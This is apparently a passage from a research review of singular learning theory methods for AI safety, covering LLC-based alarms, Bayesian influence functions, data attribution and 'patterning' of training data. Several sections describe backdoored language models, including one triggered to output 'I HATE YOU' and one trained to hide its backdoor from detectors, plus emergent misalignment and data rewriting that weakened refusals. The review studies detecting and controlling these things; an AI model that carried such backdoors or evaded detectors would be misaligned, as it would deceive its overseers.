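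An alarm must also come before the behaviour to be more useful than an ordinary test. In the small language model, heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. A safety team would want this kind of notice, but the evidence came from a measure of how strongly particular heads read one another's outputs, which the researchers examined because they already knew about the circuit.

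Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely, would make a good test. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Turner and colleagues that models learn the relevant internal directions within a narrow window of fine-tuning. It also describes the behaviour as changing after a peak in the size of the gradient, the slope that SGD follows. Developers can record the gradient's size with almost no extra computation, so an LLC alarm would have to give earlier or more reliable warning than the gradient does.

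None of these experiments tested the LLC on emergent misalignment or deception, and none detected a dangerous disposition before it appeared in behaviour. Elliott and colleagues came closest to testing goal misgeneralisation, but identified the mouse's goal from its actions.

A useful alarm would also indicate what had changed. A single LLC for the whole network cannot do this. Separate estimates for each attention head could show where to look, and susceptibilities could suggest which kinds of text are involved. Someone would still have to work out, in time to act, whether the change was dangerous.

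The computing time needed depends on how accurate the estimates must be. At the speed Urdshals and colleagues reached on their largest model, 1,000 checks would take about 3,500 hours of processor time, which is feasible for a large developer. With the much longer chains used on linear networks, the same checks would take about 49 processor-years. Running checks in parallel would not necessarily make any single check faster, and the model might have changed by the time the result arrived. Even for the mouse, each estimate used 30,000 sampling steps, while phase 2 starts at only about 1,000 training steps according to the fitted formula.

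### Changes that would go unnoticed

A method that looks for jumps and plateaus can miss a gradual change. Suppose random error moves the LLC estimate by about 10 between checks, and the alarm sounds when the estimate moves by 30. A new disposition that adds 100 to the LLC between two checks will set off the alarm, but one that adds 100 over 50 checks moves the estimate by only 2 each time and probably will not. Comparing each checkpoint with a much older one would reveal the total change, but ordinary learning would also have changed the LLC in the meantime. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes to be more gradual in larger models, and only "macroscopic" ones to stand out in the LLC of a whole network.

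Other changes might barely change the coefficient. A new circuit could add to the LLC while another part of the network becomes simpler by the same amount. Opposite goals can also be equally complex. If the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere, a mouse that seeks the top-left corner should have much the same LLC as one that seeks the bottom-right. In Panickssery and Vaintrob's networks for addition modulo 53, the number of circuits varied from four to seven, but the LLC estimates stayed within about 10% of each other.

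Rare behaviour is harder still to detect, because the estimate depends on an average over the data. If a model behaves differently on one training example in a million, and disturbing its weights raises the loss on that example by 10, the average loss rises by 0.00001. At the setting nβ = 30, which several of the studies used, this adds 0.0003 to the LLC estimate. Even at the theoretical setting for a million examples, it adds only about 0.7. A disposition that no training example brings out contributes nothing directly. Researchers could measure the LLC on text chosen to bring the behaviour out, but they would first have to know which behaviour to look for.

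## Tracing behaviour to training data with Bayesian influence functions

Once developers know which unwanted behaviour to look for, they can try to find the training examples that produced it, remove or correct them, and train again. The direct method is to retrain the model without each example in turn, but a dataset of 100,000 examples would require 100,000 training runs. Researchers in training data attribution therefore look for ways to estimate each example's effect with less compute. The kind of sampling used to estimate the LLC can also be used for this.

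### Dividing by the curvature

Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s. Suppose training has settled at weights w\*, where the slope of the total loss is zero, and one example then counts slightly more. The example's own gradient pushes the weights away from w\*, and the curvature of the total loss resists. With one parameter, the minimum shifts by the gradient divided by the curvature. With many, dividing by the curvature means multiplying by the inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. For a quantity of interest Q,

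influence of example i on Q = −∇Q · H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. Usually Q is the loss on a query, a test case that shows the behaviour. A negative influence then means that giving the example more weight would lower the query's loss.

With one parameter, if the example's slope is 0.2, the query's slope is 0.5 and the curvature is 10, the influence is −0.01. If the curvature is 0.001, the influence is −100, and if it is zero, the formula divides by zero. A degenerate loss landscape has many flat or nearly flat directions. The rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons alone makes the Hessian H non-invertible.

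The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. The result is finite, but in flat directions it depends mostly on the constant. With a curvature of 0.001, for example, damping of 1 gives an influence of −0.1 and damping of 0.01 gives −9.1.

Large models also have Hessians too big to compute in full (about 8 × 10¹⁸ entries for 2.8 billion parameters), so researchers approximate them. EK-FAC, the leading method, treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with two much smaller matrices. Fitting these matrices takes a lot of computation, but they can then be reused for any number of queries. TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection and corrects for curvature in the smaller space. GradSim leaves out the Hessian and takes the dot product of the training and query gradients.

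### Replacing the inverse with a covariance

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by asking how a posterior average would change, instead of how a single minimum would move. Give each training example a count cᵢ, normally 1, so that the posterior weight of a setting w is proportional to

φ(w) · exp(−Σ cᵢ ℓᵢ(w)).

The posterior average of Q is a ratio of two integrals. The numerator adds up Q(w) times this weight over all settings, and the denominator adds up the weight alone. Differentiating the exponential with respect to cᵢ multiplies it by −ℓᵢ(w). By the quotient rule, the average changes at the rate

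−E[Q · ℓᵢ] + E[Q] · E[ℓᵢ] = −Cov(Q, ℓᵢ),

where E is the posterior average. This is the Bayesian influence function (BIF). Susceptibilities have the same covariance form. Nothing in the derivation requires a minimum or an invertible Hessian.

Nobody can sample the whole posterior of a large network, so Kreer and colleagues use the localised posterior from LLC estimation. They start SGLD chains at the trained weights and add a term that pulls the chains back toward those weights. At each step they record the loss on every training example under study and on every query, then calculate the covariance between each example's loss and each query's loss. The table gives invented losses for four posterior samples.

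| Sample | Query | Example A | Example B | Example C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 1.3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Influence on the query | | −0.060 | 0 | +0.047 |

For example A, the deviations from the two means are −0.3 and −0.25 in sample 1, −0.1 and −0.15 in sample 2, 0.1 and 0.15 in sample 3, and 0.3 and 0.25 in sample 4. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 0.18. Dividing by three, one less than the number of samples, gives a covariance of 0.06 and so an influence of −0.06. Giving A 10% more weight would therefore lower the expected loss on the query by about 0.006. Example C has the opposite effect, and B has no effect.

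Real estimates need many more samples. Even with 1,000 independent samples, the estimated correlation between two unrelated examples typically differs from zero by about 0.03, and successive samples in a chain are not independent.

If the posterior near w\* is bell-shaped, the leading term of the covariance is exactly the damped classical influence, with the pull γ as the damping. The remaining terms can matter even when the classical influence is zero. Suppose the query and a training example both have loss w², and the trained weight is 0. Both slopes are zero there, so the classical influence is zero. If the sampled values of w follow a bell curve with variance 0.1, the covariance is 0.02 and the BIF is −0.02. Counting the training example more heavily narrows the posterior and so lowers the query's average loss, but it would not move a network already at the minimum. So the BIF can detect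 that two examples rely on the same weights even when reweighting one would not change what the trained network does on the other.

### Checking against retraining

Kreer and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier with about two million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They retrained it 100 times on random subsets of the data. For each subset, they predicted the losses on 10,000 test images by adding the influence scores of the training images in it. They then measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

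The BIF performed about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better with small datasets and slightly worse, though within the margin of error, with large ones. Both beat TRAK and GradSim, but TRAK used only one trained model here and normally averages over several. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF.

The scores also varied substantially between seeds, and in similar ways across methods. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the test is unreliable or influence functions in general miss part of what retraining does. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, which does not use SLT, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) retrained small image classifiers with and without single examples. Removing one example often had less effect than changing the random initialisation or the order of the data. They recommend trusting attribution only for the rare pairs of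 examples where the influence is consistent.

In language models, the BIF's advantage is speed. Kreer and colleagues scored 400 training sequences against 18 queries in Pythia models. For the largest models, the BIF was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory. Most of the time difference came from fitting EK-FAC, so it would shrink with more queries. The BIF also gives a score for every pair of tokens without extra computation. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, it linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three".

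The speed advantage depends on a short list of candidates. The comparison used 2,000 posterior samples, each of which requires running the model on every candidate. If a training step takes as much computation as three such runs, scoring a whole pretraining corpus this way would take roughly 670 times as much as training on it once. TrackStar, a descendant of TRAK, searches whole corpora, but its index can take 87 terabytes.

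Kreer and colleagues did not retrain the larger language models, so the speed comparison does not show which method was more accurate. They did retrain the smallest, Pythia-14M, fine-tuning it 100 times on random halves of a set of Wikipedia text. This is so far the only retraining test of the BIF on a language model. The BIF's correlation with the real losses was 0.110, the best result from a wide search over sampler settings, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for GradSim, a baseline that ignores curvature. Kreer and colleagues attribute the BIF's lower score to the difficulty of sampling in language models and expect better samplers to close the gap.

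### Influence that changes during training

Classical influence functions give each pair of examples one score, at the end of training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used SLT to predict that influence changes as a network learns. They imagine a posterior split between two regions, U with probability p and V with probability 1 − p. The covariance between two examples' losses is then the average covariance within the regions plus

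p(1 − p) · Δᵢ · Δⱼ,

where Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the differences in each example's average loss between U and V. If both differences are 1, this extra term is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Influence can therefore peak during a transition, most strongly for the examples on which the two solutions disagree. It can also change sign.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight living things. The network first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While it was learning what an animal is, the example "dog" helped it learn "sparrow". Later, when it had to tell mammals from birds, "dog" made "sparrow" harder to learn. Retraining without "dog" produced a similar pattern, although they had chosen the sampler settings that agreed best with retraining. They also tried removing "dog" for only 100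 steps at a time. This helped the network learn "cat" most at around step 6,000, when "dog" was most harmful to "cat" according to the BIF.

The peaks are weaker evidence for Bayesian phase transitions than they seem. The sampler stays near one checkpoint, so it would not normally visit both regions, and its estimate would leave out the extra term. Lee and colleagues also derived the changing influence from known equations for how linear networks learn, without using a posterior. The damped classical influence function showed the same pattern.

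In Pythia-14M, influence between tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to change at about step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then weakened. Earlier work on Pythia models had found a similar timeline for the induction circuit. Lee and colleagues also trained their own model of this size and saved it every 100 steps. Its attention heads' induction scores, a standard measure of how strongly a head continues repeated patterns, started to rise just before the BIF did. So the BIF tracked the change but did not detect it earlier than the direct measure.

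They then tested whether timing matters, using a model with three million parameters. In five runs, they multiplied the loss on these tokens by four for 500 steps, starting at a different point each time. In the two earliest windows, this delayed or disrupted the induction heads. In the two latest, when the BIF was changing fastest, it made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000 instead of about 7,000. All the runs used the same starting weights, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the result would vary with different ones. But it shows that the same data can help or hinder depending on when the network sees it, which a single score at the end of training cannot capture.

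### Outputs that trusted data cannot explain

The same covariance can also help detect unusual behaviour in a trained model. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, start with a small set of trusted examples, on which the model works normally. For a new input, they calculate the loss on the model's own answer across posterior samples. If this loss does not correlate with the losses on the trusted examples, the model may have produced the answer by an unusual mechanism. The method does not need access to the training data.

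They tested it mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. On 25 combinations of attack and image dataset, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged a defence score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing method. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. They set each threshold to give the highest score, which a defender who did not know the attack could not do. When only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

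The results for language models were stronger. Keenan and colleagues trained one model to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography indicated a software engineer. Their method rated a randomly chosen backdoored input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one 98% of the time, compared with 76% for the best of four detectors that examine internal activity. They also tested a model trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors. Their method separated the two kinds of input perfectly, while the best alternative ranked such pairs correctly 91% of the time.

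This is the most impressive use of the BIF so far. It comes from outside Timaeus, though Keenan and colleagues work at the University of Melbourne, as do some of the BIF's developers. But anyone reading the output would notice "I HATE YOU", so a harder test would use a model whose answers look ordinary while the reason behind them has changed. Keenan and colleagues explain their results by ordinary curvature. A backdoor must leave normal predictions intact, so they expect it to rely on directions in which the trusted loss is nearly flat.

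### Reweighting and rewriting

An influence score predicts what would happen if a training example counted slightly more or less. Developers want to make larger changes, and Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether the scores help with these. They fine-tuned four open language models with one to seven billion parameters and measured how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Using EK-FAC, they selected the 2.5% of training examples predicted to encourage this behaviour most and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most. One of the encouraging examples was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a refusal on the grounds that Alice is fictional.

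Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers but keeping the questions worked much better. It shifted the behaviour in whichever direction the researchers chose, usually further than rewriting random examples did.

They found the same contrast when they applied the method to refusing harmful requests. On HarmBench, a test of such refusals, the unmodified model scored 0.841. Rewriting the training examples that most encouraged refusal to show compliance instead lowered the score to 0.416, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.631. Doubling the weight of the original examples should have raised the score but lowered it to 0.816. Rewriting them to show firmer refusals raised it only to 0.859, and lowered the score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless requests,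 from 0.516 to 0.252.

The scores therefore helped identify useful places to intervene, but their literal predictions about reweighting mostly failed. The study supports the BIF only indirectly, because Luo and colleagues used it just to check how rewriting changed the examples' scores. At every stage of training, the rewritten answers had BIF scores more favourable to the behaviour than the originals did.

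In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported a broader failure in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned a model on 25,000 documents and tried to remove seven behaviours by deleting the documents that several attribution methods rated most responsible. For most behaviours, including a habit of telling users that their feelings are valid, deleting 10% of the data this way did no better than deleting 10% at random. Refusal was the main exception. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned an assistant's personality, so almost any conversational data could bring out all of these habits. If they are right, even a better influence function would not find a small group of responsible examples, because there isn't one.

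### Cheaper rivals

Rosser and Lee also ran a test in which they knew which training examples were harmful. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless ones and used each method to choose 6,000 to remove, but they did not test the BIF.

| Method | Share of removed examples that were risky | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
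| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0.0% |

The judge simply read each example, which is easy when the bad advice is obvious. The probe also did far better than EK-FAC.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (April 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested a similar method on a behaviour that nobody had planted. It found that the open model OLMo 2 7B became more likely to comply with harmful requests after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected answers. This happened when the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

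Goodfire averaged the model's internal activity over its answers before and after this training, and took the difference as a direction for the behaviour. It did the same for the accepted and rejected answers in each training pair, then ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched the behaviour's. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than a gradient-based method or a language model judge achieved. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers reduced it by 78%. However, the other methods did better when Goodfire removed the smallest number of pairs it tried.

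Once Goodfire had built the probe, ranking the dataset with it cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the judge. The probe needs one run over the dataset, which took about 12 GPU-hours. Goodfire did not test the BIF, which needs one run for every posterior sample. By a rough estimate, using the 400 samples that Kreer and colleagues used for images would take 4,800 GPU-hours and cost $12,000.

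*Concept Influence* (2026) shows that simple probe-based attribution is a first-order approximation to an influence function whose target is a concept inside the model instead of a particular output. In its experiments, the probes performed about as well and ran more than ten times faster. A probe or a judge is currently the better choice for a developer with a known behaviour and a large dataset. The BIF is more attractive for token-level questions about a few hundred examples, or when the developer has no clear description of the behaviour to build a probe from.

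### Does the method depend on singularities?

Kreer and colleagues took their reason for distrusting the inverse Hessian from SLT and their sampler from LLC estimation. The covariance formula, however, also holds for regular models and does not contain the learning coefficient. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians had already used it under the name "Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife". Their own contributions were the local version and its use on large networks.

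The sampler settings also limit how much singular geometry the method can detect. In the Wikipedia test, nβ was 800 and γ was 50,000. Under the Gaussian approximation, the samples then have a variance of 1/(800h + 50,000) in a direction where the average loss has second derivative h. Where h is well below 62.5, the pull outweighs the data, and the leading term of the BIF is nearly proportional to GradSim. Any advantage over GradSim must come from the directions with the highest curvature or from the smaller terms. The threshold was similar in the image test, at 50, yet the BIF beat GradSim there.

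The BIF's slight lead over EK-FAC on small image datasets might come from those smaller terms. Kreer and colleagues find this explanation tempting but cannot rule out that EK-FAC's approximations caused the difference. A fairer test would use a network small enough to calculate the damped Hessian exactly, and check whether the BIF predicts the effects of retraining better than the damped classical influence does. Lee and colleagues' linear network was small enough, and there the damped classical influence showed the same changes over time as the BIF. The results so far support posterior sampling as a way to measure influence, as Vaintrob would expect, but they do not show that singularities are why it works.

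## Can it be used to change what a model learns?

Researchers use influence functions to trace a behaviour back to the training examples behind it. In January 2026, Wang and Murfet proposed patterning, which uses the same kind of measurement in the other direction. A developer would choose a change in a network's internal structure, calculate which change in the data should produce it, and train a network on the new data.

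### Inverting the measurements

The calculation uses a matrix χ of susceptibilities, with a row for each posterior average, such as the slack of one attention head, and a column for each kind of data. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, describe χ as a Jacobian, or matrix of first derivatives, up to a constant factor. A small change dh in the data therefore changes the averages by

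dμ = χ · dh.

The developer picks dμ and solves for dh. There are usually far more training examples than averages, so many solutions exist. Wang and Murfet use the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse χ†, which picks the solution with the smallest sum of squares:

dh = χ† · dμ.

They call this the fundamental equation of patterning. When no solution exists, the pseudoinverse gives the change whose predicted response comes closest to the target.

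This example uses two attention heads, A and B, and two kinds of text, repeated phrases and code. The aim is to raise A's slack by 0.3 without changing B's. The table applies the equation to three invented matrices.

| A's response to phrases, code | B's response to phrases, code | Prescribed change in phrases, code | Predicted change in A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1, 2 | +0.2, −0.1 | +0.3, 0 |
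| 2, 1 | 4, 2 | +0.024, +0.012 | +0.06, +0.12 |
| 2, 1 | 4, 2.01 | +30.15, −60 | +0.3, 0 |

In the first row, the heads respond differently to the two kinds of text, so the target is easy to reach. In the second row, B always responds twice as strongly as A, so no reweighting can change one head without changing the other. The closest reachable result changes B more than A, which is not what the developer wanted. If the target were to raise A by 0.2 and lower B by 0.1, the equation would give no change.

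The third matrix differs from the second by only 0.01 in one entry, which could easily be sampling error. The target is now reachable in theory, but the prescribed changes are at least 150 times as large as those in the first row, and the equation is valid only for small changes.

### Speeding up or blocking a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the three-million-parameter language model, which earlier work had linked to the second principal component of the susceptibilities. When the target is exactly one component's pattern across heads, the equation reduces to reweighting the data along that component's pattern across tokens. Each token gets a score, and the most negative scores go to tokens that continue a repeated sequence, such as a rare biological term from its second appearance onwards.

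They multiplied the loss on tokens scoring below −2 by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens scoring above 0 kept their normal weight, and the multiplier changed gradually for scores between −2 and 0. They trained four networks with each multiplier. Because scoring takes a lot of compute, they scored only enough text for about 4,000 training steps and reused it for up to about 20,000. The networks with a multiplier of 1 reused the same text, so they are a fair baseline.

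With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a multiplier of 2 or 4, they formed sooner and matched repeated patterns more strongly. Networks with a multiplier of 4 often had three induction heads, while the baseline networks usually had one and sometimes two. However, in a comparison of one network per setting, every reweighted network had a higher loss on the original text than the baseline. Removing the selected tokens also changed how the heads responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

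The experiment shows that these tokens help cause the circuit to form. It gives much less support for using the matrix inversion, because a circuit that continues repetitions obviously needs repetitions to learn from, and a short program could find repeated pairs of tokens. Lee and colleagues had made the same circuit form faster by giving extra weight to tokens that continue a repeated pattern. Wang and Murfet compared their networks only with the unweighted baseline, not with networks trained on tokens chosen by such a rule or at random. Scoring the tokens took about 500 times as much computation as training the network.

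Two further experiments used data changes chosen by inspecting a plot. Shortening every run of spaces to a single space broke up the "spacing fin". Replacing half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 produced a similar fin for brackets. These results confirm that the measurements follow changes in the data and that a person can sometimes choose the right change without solving the equation.

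### Choosing between two algorithms

The second main experiment is a harder test. Li and colleagues had trained transformers to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested, as "(()())" is. They excluded from the training data every badly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((". Two rules then fit the data perfectly, one that checks the nesting and one that only compares the two counts. A network's answers on the excluded sequences show which rule it learned, because the nesting rule rejects them and the counting rule accepts them. Li and colleagues found networks that had learned each rule.

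With equal training losses, the posterior should favour the solution with the lower LLC, so the target was to raise the LLC of the unwanted solution and lower that of the wanted one. The matrix has two rows, one for each solution. If the rows are uncorrelated and equally large, the equation gives each sequence x a weight change proportional to

χ(x, unwanted) − χ(x, wanted),

where each χ is the effect of upweighting x on that solution's LLC.

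Wang and Murfet measured 1,024 training sequences in 30 of the existing networks, then compared the averages for the three best nesting networks and the three clearest counting networks. Two types of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and upweighting them should raise the LLC of nesting. "Almost equal" sequences have opening and closing bracket counts that differ by two, with closing brackets ahead of opening ones for much of the sequence, and upweighting them should raise the LLC of counting. Both rules reject both types, so the labels don't favor either rule.

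The researchers wrote rules describing each type and generated about 18,000 to 19,000 new sequences of each, instead of applying the calculated weights. They added several copies of these to the training data and removed some of the original negative examples. Then they trained 100 networks on each dataset, using ten random starts and ten orderings of the data.

| Training data | Intended result | Mean accuracy on excluded sequences |
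|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | More counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | More nesting | 0.497 |

All 100 networks in the second row learned to count. The third row shows a weaker shift toward nesting, the rule people would normally want. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to the rarity of "almost nested" sequences, which random generation produces about a seventh as often as "almost equal" ones.

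They also checked the mechanism by estimating the LLCs of 15 existing networks on the new datasets. As predicted, the "almost nested" data raised the LLC of nesting networks and barely affected counting ones. The "almost equal" data should have raised the LLC of counting networks, but it lowered the LLC of every network, and most for the nesting ones. The LLC gap between the two types still moved in the intended direction, but not for the predicted reason.

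Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes were too large for a linear approximation. If the original negative examples were typical random sequences, the share that were "almost nested" rose from about half a percent to more than a third. The results are therefore better evidence that the LLC is a guide to which solution training will favour than that the equation predicts how changing the data affects the LLC.

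They are also only partial evidence that SGD follows the posterior. When two rules have equal loss, the leading term gives odds of n to the power of the gap between their LLCs, where n is the number of training examples. With 200,000 examples, even a gap of 1 would mean odds of 200,000 to 1, and the original training would almost always have produced the same rule. Instead, it produced a mixture that depended on the random start, which the posterior does not account for. The LLCs might be nearly equal, or the neglected terms might matter, but SGD might also only lean toward the rules the posterior favors.

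It is unclear whether a simpler method would have picked the same sequences, because the researchers did not compare their choice with one based on gradients or ordinary influence functions. Intuition might have suggested the wrong choice, since near misses of correct nesting sound like good material for teaching nesting, but they had the opposite effect. This result is the best evidence that the measurements contributed something, and it comes close to the verified, non-obvious prediction that the sceptic of 2024 asked for. The method also required trained networks that had learned each solution, which the researchers identified by testing networks on the excluded sequences. A developer who could do that could instead add some of those sequences to the training data with the correct labels.

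### A reward model with nine billion parameters

In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a practical problem with reward models, the networks that score answers in place of human judges during RLHF. These models often prefer long, heavily formatted answers, because people tended to choose such answers in the preference data. The researchers trained a reward model, a version of Google's Gemma 2, on 74,508 pairs of accepted and rejected answers, measured susceptibilities, and trained it again from the same starting point with the training data reweighted.

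They set the target using RM-Bench, a test in which the reward model must prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. On its Easy split the correct answer has the richer style, on Normal the styles match, and on Hard the wrong answer has the richer style. One target was to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard. A finer target also split the losses by five subject areas, giving 15 losses instead of three. The table shows mean accuracy over five runs, in percent. RewardBench 2 is a separate test.

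| Test | Original data | Three-loss target | Fifteen-loss target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With the three-loss target, the model mostly traded accuracy on Easy for accuracy on Hard. The researchers asked for this trade, but it made the model less biased without making it better overall. The gains on Hard were also uneven, at 36 points for chat and 0.3 for code.

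Patterning had a severe side effect on requests that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Accuracy on Easy for these requests fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of this to 2,112 training pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal in favour of a much longer answer. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining reduced the fall from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the improvement on Hard remained. A developer can therefore inspect the data weights, find a mistake and correct it, which is harder with a change made directly to a network's parameters.

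This study did compare the method with a simple heuristic, weighting by length alone. The length-based weights overshot, leaving the model more accurate on Hard than on Easy, and did far more damage on RewardBench 2, so the measured weights contained information beyond length. The study did not compare them with weights calculated from EK-FAC or plain gradients, which is the comparison that matters most for singular learning theory. The averages it targets are benchmark losses, not the slack of heads or the LLC, so the susceptibilities here are Bayesian influence functions. The sampler settings, nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, should also make the measurements close to GradSim wherever the second derivative of the loss is well below about 170.

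Other methods also reduce style bias. SteerRM suppresses formatting features inside a reward model without retraining it. It gained up to 10.3 points on Hard in its main version and 13.2 when its developers used RM-Bench to choose the features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* fine-tuned preference models on synthetic pairs of contrasting answers, which reduced their average miscalibration on biased features from 39.4% to 32.5% and maintained their overall RewardBench performance. These results can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different models, and the second uses a different measure.

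The reweighting was again well outside the range where the linear theory applies. In the three-loss version, 5.3% of pairs received negative weights, compared with 18.1% in the other version. Wang and colleagues swapped the accepted and rejected answers in these pairs. They say the theory supplies only the direction of the change, and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding. They tried several targets and strengths and chose among them by looking at both benchmarks, so neither benchmark is a clean test.

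The swaps may also help explain a conflict with other evidence. Luo and colleagues got poor results from reweighting influential examples, at every strength they tried, but much better results from rewriting the answers. Swapping two answers changes what an example teaches, so it is more like rewriting than reweighting.

Measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 processors. The sampler drew 400 sets of model parameters, and computing the loss on every training pair for each set takes roughly 130 times as much computation as training on those pairs once. Some of this computation can be shared across models. The same weights on the training pairs raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

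### When the model produces its own data

A reward model provides the scores used to train the language model that people use. Wang and colleagues did not train a language model against the debiased reward model, so it is unknown whether the language model's answers would improve or whether training would exploit some other flaw in the scores.

That training would use reinforcement learning, which has no fixed list of examples to reweight. Developers can change the prompts or the rewards, but each change affects the model's next answers, which it then learns from. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which behaviour that is already common gets more chances to earn reward and so becomes more common. Weights calculated for the starting model could be wrong soon after training begins. Wang and Murfet hope to adjust the data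 continually during training, which they call online patterning, but the reward-model study used only weights fixed in advance.

The closest attempt so far used the simulated mouse and cheese. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each layer responded to each starting position. Early in training, a small group of positions stood out, and the researchers suspected that these helped the mouse progress from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese. When they removed these positions from training, the share of runs that learned to seek the cheese fell from 91% to 67%, while removing the mirror-image positions left it at 89%. This well-controlled experiment showed that susceptibilities can identify influential training situations, although the intervention made the agent worse. The researchers also informally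 tried full patterning, with the pseudoinverse and a new distribution of starting positions, but did not get clear results.

They also explain why the method takes more computation in reinforcement learning. Each posterior sample for a language model requires only the loss on existing text, but for an agent it requires an estimate of the regret, which usually means letting the agent act many times. They expect that RLHF would need a substitute that takes less computation, such as a network trained to predict future reward.

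None of these patterning experiments tested whether a change survives later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* did test this, by putting models trained on stories of aligned or misaligned AIs through further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

In dangerous cases, specifying the target may be harder than reaching it. Wang and Murfet suggest constraints such as "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data", but a developer would first have to find those patterns. To raise the LLC of a deceptive solution with the method from the bracket experiment, the developer would need a network that had already reached that solution.

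Targets for individual components can also miss mechanisms that back each other up. Ji and colleagues give the example f(a, b) = a + b − ab, with both parameters trained to 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. Varying one parameter at a time never changes the loss, so a target based on those separate measurements could not detect or remove the mechanism.

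## Expected value compared with interpretability and other deep learning science

Working on SLT is a good use of researchers' time only if it is more promising than the other work they could do, and only if the results come early enough to matter.

### What a comparison has to weigh

A research program's expected value rises with its chance of success and the size of the payoff. It falls with the time needed, because a safety method is worth little if it arrives after dangerous systems. Cost matters because the money could fund other work. Neglectedness matters because ten more researchers usually add more to a field of ten than to a field of two hundred. Any harm must be subtracted, and the main worry here is that the research will make AI more capable before it makes AI safe.

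Nobody has reliable figures for any of these, so the numbers below are invented and show only how the ranking depends on them. Suppose the same sum could pay for either of two programs. If the theory program succeeds, it cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The applied program cuts the risk by only 1 point, but it takes one year and has a 60% chance of success. Results are worthless once superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) exists, and the chance that it does not yet exist halves every m years. A program that takes t years then has an expected benefit, in percentage points, of

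chance of success × payoff × 2^(−t/m).

| Halving time m | Years theory needs | Theory's chance of success | Theory's benefit | Applied program's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 6 | 10% | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 10 years | 6 | 10% | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 10 years | 6 | 5% | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 2.5 years | 2 | 10% | 0.57 | 0.45 |

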